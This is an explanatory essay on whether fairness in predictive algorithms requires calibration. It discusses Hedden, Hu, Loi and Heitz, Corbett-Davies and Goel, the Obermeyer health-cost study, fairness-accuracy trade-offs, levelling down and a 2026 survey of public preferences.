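The predictor violates every one of the eleven criteria except calibration by group, even though the rooms have equal base rates. The results differ between rooms because the first has clearer cases, which is the problem of infra-marginality again. Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of the other ten criteria, although violating one may be evidence of some other fault, such as reliance on race. He admits that rooms, unlike races, are not a basis of oppression and don't affect how people behave. But a single fair predictor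 that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require it.

The example can't show that fairness requires calibration. Its coin labels are the Bayes score, which is always calibrated by group, so no example built on the best possible score could count against calibration. Hedden argues for calibration on separate grounds. If a score were not calibrated by group, the same number would be evidence of different probabilities in different groups, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Hedden notes that this argument supports only sufficiency.

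The two rooms in the example also have different positive predictive values and different false omission rates, so if Hedden is right, fairness requires neither equal error rates nor predictive parity of yes-or-no decisions.

Calibration can also conflict with the idea that a fair model should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins had no labels, but everyone in one room had a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in the other had one with a 0.3 chance. Only a score based on the room could then be calibrated by room. In that case, Hedden would be inclined to let the score depend on the group. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so scores that ignore gender can overstate women's risk. Some places, including Wisconsin, have adopted gender-specific tools for this reason.

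*People are not coins* (2022) argues, in reply to Hedden, that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. On that view, a conclusion about coins may not apply to loans or prison sentences.

### What a score means for one person

Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that each person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size, with these outcome rates:

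| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Black, aged 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| White, aged 35 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| White, aged 20 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The average rate is 0.8 for each race, each age and each combination of the two, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the average is 0.925 for men and 0.675 for women. Emily, a white woman aged 20, therefore has an 80% risk as a white person, a 67.5% risk as a woman and a 70% risk as a white woman of 20. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person's probability depends on which group we place them in, and calibration doesn't determine which group is right. Hu adds that anyone with a general method for finding the right group could look up that group's outcome rate and wouldn't need calibration.

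Hu also points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because we could always define a group as the people the predictor gets wrong. But nobody can identify that group when making a decision. The Bayes score is calibrated for every group that the available information can identify, even when it is far from perfect. If that information were race, age and sex, Emily's Bayes score would be 0.70. Hu's objection is therefore strongest against scores calibrated for only one or two broad groups. Multicalibration reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a new fact about Emily could change her probability again.

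One way to avoid the problem is to ask only whether a model is fair to groups as a whole. Hu discusses an example by the philosopher Benjamin Eva, in which a risk score of 1/20 corresponds to a true risk of 3/80 for young drivers but only 1/40 for old drivers. At a higher score, the errors favour old drivers and offset those at 1/20, so Eva considers the algorithm fair. Hu replies that this is little consolation to an old driver whose score is too high.

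### When the answer depends on who uses the score

In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) argue that fairness requires sufficiency in some cases but not in others. They equate unfairness with a form of wrongful discrimination. On their account, without animosity or a belief that one group is inferior, a practice counts as discrimination only if it makes members of a socially important group worse off than others.

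In their first case, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation service whose scores are supposed to be the probability that they will enjoy a film. Enjoying a film is worth 1, disliking it is worth −1 and not watching is worth 0. A film with probability p therefore has an expected value of 2p − 1 and is worth watching if p is above 0.5. If the films' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule gives Ann an average benefit of 0.25 per film on offer. Suppose the scores are correct for women but 0.2 too high for men. Bob then also watches films whose true probability is between 0.3 and 0.5, which reduces his average benefit to 0.21. The service discriminates against men because it leaves them worse off than women.

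Equal error rates would not fix this. If men's false positives were films with a probability of 0.1 and women's were films with a probability of 0.4, a man would lose 0.8 on average from each mistake and a woman only 0.2.

In the second case, a judge decides which prisoners to release on parole. The only harm Loi and Heitz count is keeping someone in prison who would not reoffend. The judge uses different thresholds for men and women to equalise their error rates, and the resulting labels of "high risk" and "low risk" violate sufficiency. But men and women who would not reoffend are equally likely to stay in prison, so neither sex is worse off and there is no discrimination.

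This conclusion depends on comparing only people who would not reoffend. In the running example, the best rule satisfying separation has a false positive rate of 0.16 in both groups. If selection means detention, the rule wrongly detains about 55 of the 1,000 people in group A and 105 of the 1,000 in group B, because more people in group B would not reoffend. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that averaging the harm over everyone leads to a different condition, but they show that this condition doesn't require sufficiency either.

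The two cases also differ in that Ann and Bob rely on the score itself, while the prisoners are affected by a two-valued label that the judge may derive from a perfectly calibrated score. The prisoners' case therefore counts against requiring predictive parity of decisions, as does Hedden's coin example. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, makes the broader claim that in ordinary hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

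### Calibrated scores that ignore useful information

Even if fairness requires calibration, a calibrated score can still be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. If minority and other applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. A developer who overlooks important features can unintentionally have the same effect.

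In the running example, the calibrated score that gives everyone their group's average (0.65 or 0.33) selects all of group A and none of group B at a threshold of 0.5. A lender who wanted to exclude group B less conspicuously could use the true risks for group A and the average of 0.33 only for group B. These scores are also calibrated by group. Accuracy stays at 81% in group A but falls to 67% in group B, where the lender rejects everyone, including the 100 people with a 90% chance of repaying.

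Aiming for accuracy would discourage replacing group B's true risks with their average, because doing so raises that group's square loss from 0.135 to 0.221. A developer who wants only calibration has no reason to use the information that the average leaves out.

Liu and colleagues argued from their theorem that calibration by group is an adequate standard of fairness only for tasks where unconstrained learning is already acceptable, because ordinary training tends towards calibration anyway. Someone who thinks that ordinary training on arrest records perpetuates past discrimination can't expect a calibration requirement to prevent it.

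### A score that predicts the wrong outcome

A study by Obermeyer and colleagues gives the best-known example of a calibrated score that still understated a group's needs. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra-care programmes, and such tools assessed about 200 million people a year, according to a 2019 estimate. The algorithm in the study used predicted health costs as a measure of need. Modenesi and colleagues explain that it was roughly calibrated for costs across racial groups, but Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients.

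Suppose two patients are equally ill, but a health system will spend $6,000 on the Black patient and $8,000 on the white patient. Ranking patients by predicted cost would give the white patient priority, even if the predictions were perfect. According to *The Fairness Field Guide*, 17.7% of the patients whom a real algorithm of this kind selected for extra care were Black, and correcting the bias would have raised this to 46.5%.

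Modenesi and colleagues audited synthetic data based on the study, after converting the cost score into a prediction of chronic illness. They detected no error overall, but the prediction underestimated illness in the sickest subgroups, about a third of the records, and overestimated it in the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and the average error still differed between Black and white patients within it.

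Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because accuracy and calibration both compare the score with the recorded cost. A model that predicted cost more accurately could reproduce the disparity even more closely.

### Is there a well-defined trade-off?

In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams argue that researchers who study the trade-off rely on four unexamined assumptions: that fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed, that strict equality of some statistic is an adequate model of fairness, that both can be measured without regard to history, and that collecting more data on marginalised people is a reasonable way to reduce the conflict.

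They trace the first assumption to the mathematics of optimisation, where, for example, a company divides a fixed supply of steel between cars and planes, so making more of one means making less of the other. They also observe that researchers write about the "cost of fairness" but rarely about the cost of accuracy, which implies that only fairness needs to be justified.

The wording may well influence readers, but the mathematics doesn't require a conflict. If one model is best by both measures, the fairness-accuracy frontier is a single point. In the study of property taxes, when better data significantly changed both accuracy and fairness, it nearly always improved both. The objection therefore applies only to researchers who assume a conflict without testing for one.

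The assumption about history is more serious. If past discrimination influenced the labels, a model gains measured accuracy by repeating it. Cooper and Abrams conclude that the supposed trade-off is then between fairness and past unfairness. They wrote in 2021 that they knew of no research that explicitly modelled the effects of historical discrimination, but Blum and Stangl had modelled biased records in 2019 and found cases where a fairness constraint raises true accuracy. How much this matters depends on how inaccurate the labels are, which Cooper and Abrams don't estimate for any dataset.

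Cooper and Abrams object to collecting more data even when the labels are correct. Some researchers recommend gathering more features only for the disadvantaged group, which would improve predictions for that group without affecting anyone else. But many of these groups are already under more surveillance than others. Disclosing the same fact can also be riskier for some people, such as transgender people, who may face discrimination if they reveal their gender identity. Cooper and Abrams suggest that researchers treat surveillance as a separate constraint and ask whether a few high-quality features would be enough.

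### Judging policies by their consequences

In 2023 Corbett-Davies and Goel published a longer version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* with three co-authors. They divide formal definitions of fairness into those that limit disparities and those that limit the influence of characteristics such as race. They show that both kinds typically lead to policies that are strongly Pareto dominated, which roughly means that another available policy would be better by every standard the decision-maker cares about.

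The lender from the running example, who earns 1 on a good loan and loses 6 on a bad one, illustrates how this can happen. A loan to someone with a 0.9 chance of repaying has an expected profit of 0.3, and a loan to someone with a 0.6 chance has an expected loss of 1.8. If the lender has to select both groups at the same rate, the most profitable policy is to lend to only a tenth of each group. The last row shows an alternative in which the lender also makes 60 loans to people in group B with a 0.6 chance of repaying.

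| Policy | Loans to group A | Loans to group B | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 500 | 100 | 180 |
| Most profitable with equal selection rates | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 60 extra loans to group B | 500 | 160 | 72 |

If a loan benefits the borrower, the last policy is better for group A, group B and the lender than equal selection rates. It still involves a trade-off, since each extra loan reduces expected profit by 1.8. But the lender can now ask whether another loan to group B is worth 1.8, which is a clearer question than how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap in selection rates. The policy uses a different threshold for each group, so it might be illegal if the groups were races.

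In the 2018 version, Corbett-Davies and Goel allowed exceptions to their preference for a single threshold. Lending standards that differ by group might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and a diverse student body might benefit all students. Estimating such effects requires more evidence than a table of predictions and outcomes.

### Equality that makes some people worse off

When the lender equalizes selection rates, group A loses 400 loans and group B gains none, which philosophers call levelling down. Equal opportunity also levels down in the earlier version of the example. Full predictive parity is worse because it lowers accuracy in both groups, from 81% to 79.3% in group A and to 75.9% in group B.

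The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes comparative complaints, that someone else was treated better, from non-comparative complaints, that the treatment was bad in itself. Levelling down can answer only comparative complaints. If a lender refuses a loan to a creditworthy person in group B, rejecting someone in group A as well does not bring the person in group B any closer to getting one.

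Whether a change makes a group worse off depends on what the decision does to people. If selection means detention, the equal opportunity rule releases 164 people in group A who have a 0.6 risk of reoffending. About 98 of them would reoffend and 66 would not. A court that considers a wrongful detention more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful release should regard this as an improvement, even though accuracy falls. But the court should then also release the 300 people in group B with a risk of 0.6. It has reason to raise the threshold for everyone rather than adopt equal opportunity, unless a wrongful detention does more harm in one group than in the other.

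Past injustice is a different reason to accept a loss. Cooper and Abrams cite affirmative action, which departs from strictly equal treatment because such treatment can perpetuate earlier inequality. This argument supports giving more to people disadvantaged by past discrimination. It is hard to see how it could justify refusing loans to group A when those loans don't go to group B instead. It applies better to programmes with a fixed number of places, where every place one group loses goes to the other.

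Hedden suggests that the remedy may belong outside the model. A city that charges drivers for using busy roads could compensate poorer people by cutting their income tax instead of exempting them from the charge. Similarly, a government might leave a fair predictor alone and address injustice through reparations, criminal justice reform or different decision thresholds. Hedden concedes that such measures may be politically impossible and that a company selling a predictive model can't enact them. Changing the model may then be the best available option, even if the model is fair.

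For *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States about trade-offs in automated decisions. Most participants who had to choose between accuracy and less bias preferred accuracy: 80% for prison sentences, 78% for medical insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring. Many saw inaccuracy as a kind of unfairness, and one wrote that removing bias if it meant widespread inaccuracy "would be a greater injustice".

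The survey's wording probably pushed participants towards accuracy. It described bias as favouring people with brown hair, who have no comparable history of oppression, and some participants said that favouring one group was better than marginalising another. Bosri and colleagues chose the word "favouring" to avoid prompting socially approved answers, and acknowledge that other wording might have changed the results. The survey also paired the least biased option with "highly incorrect" results. Many of the fairness constraints researchers have measured lowered accuracy by only a point or two, and the survey didn't measure whether people would accept a loss that small.
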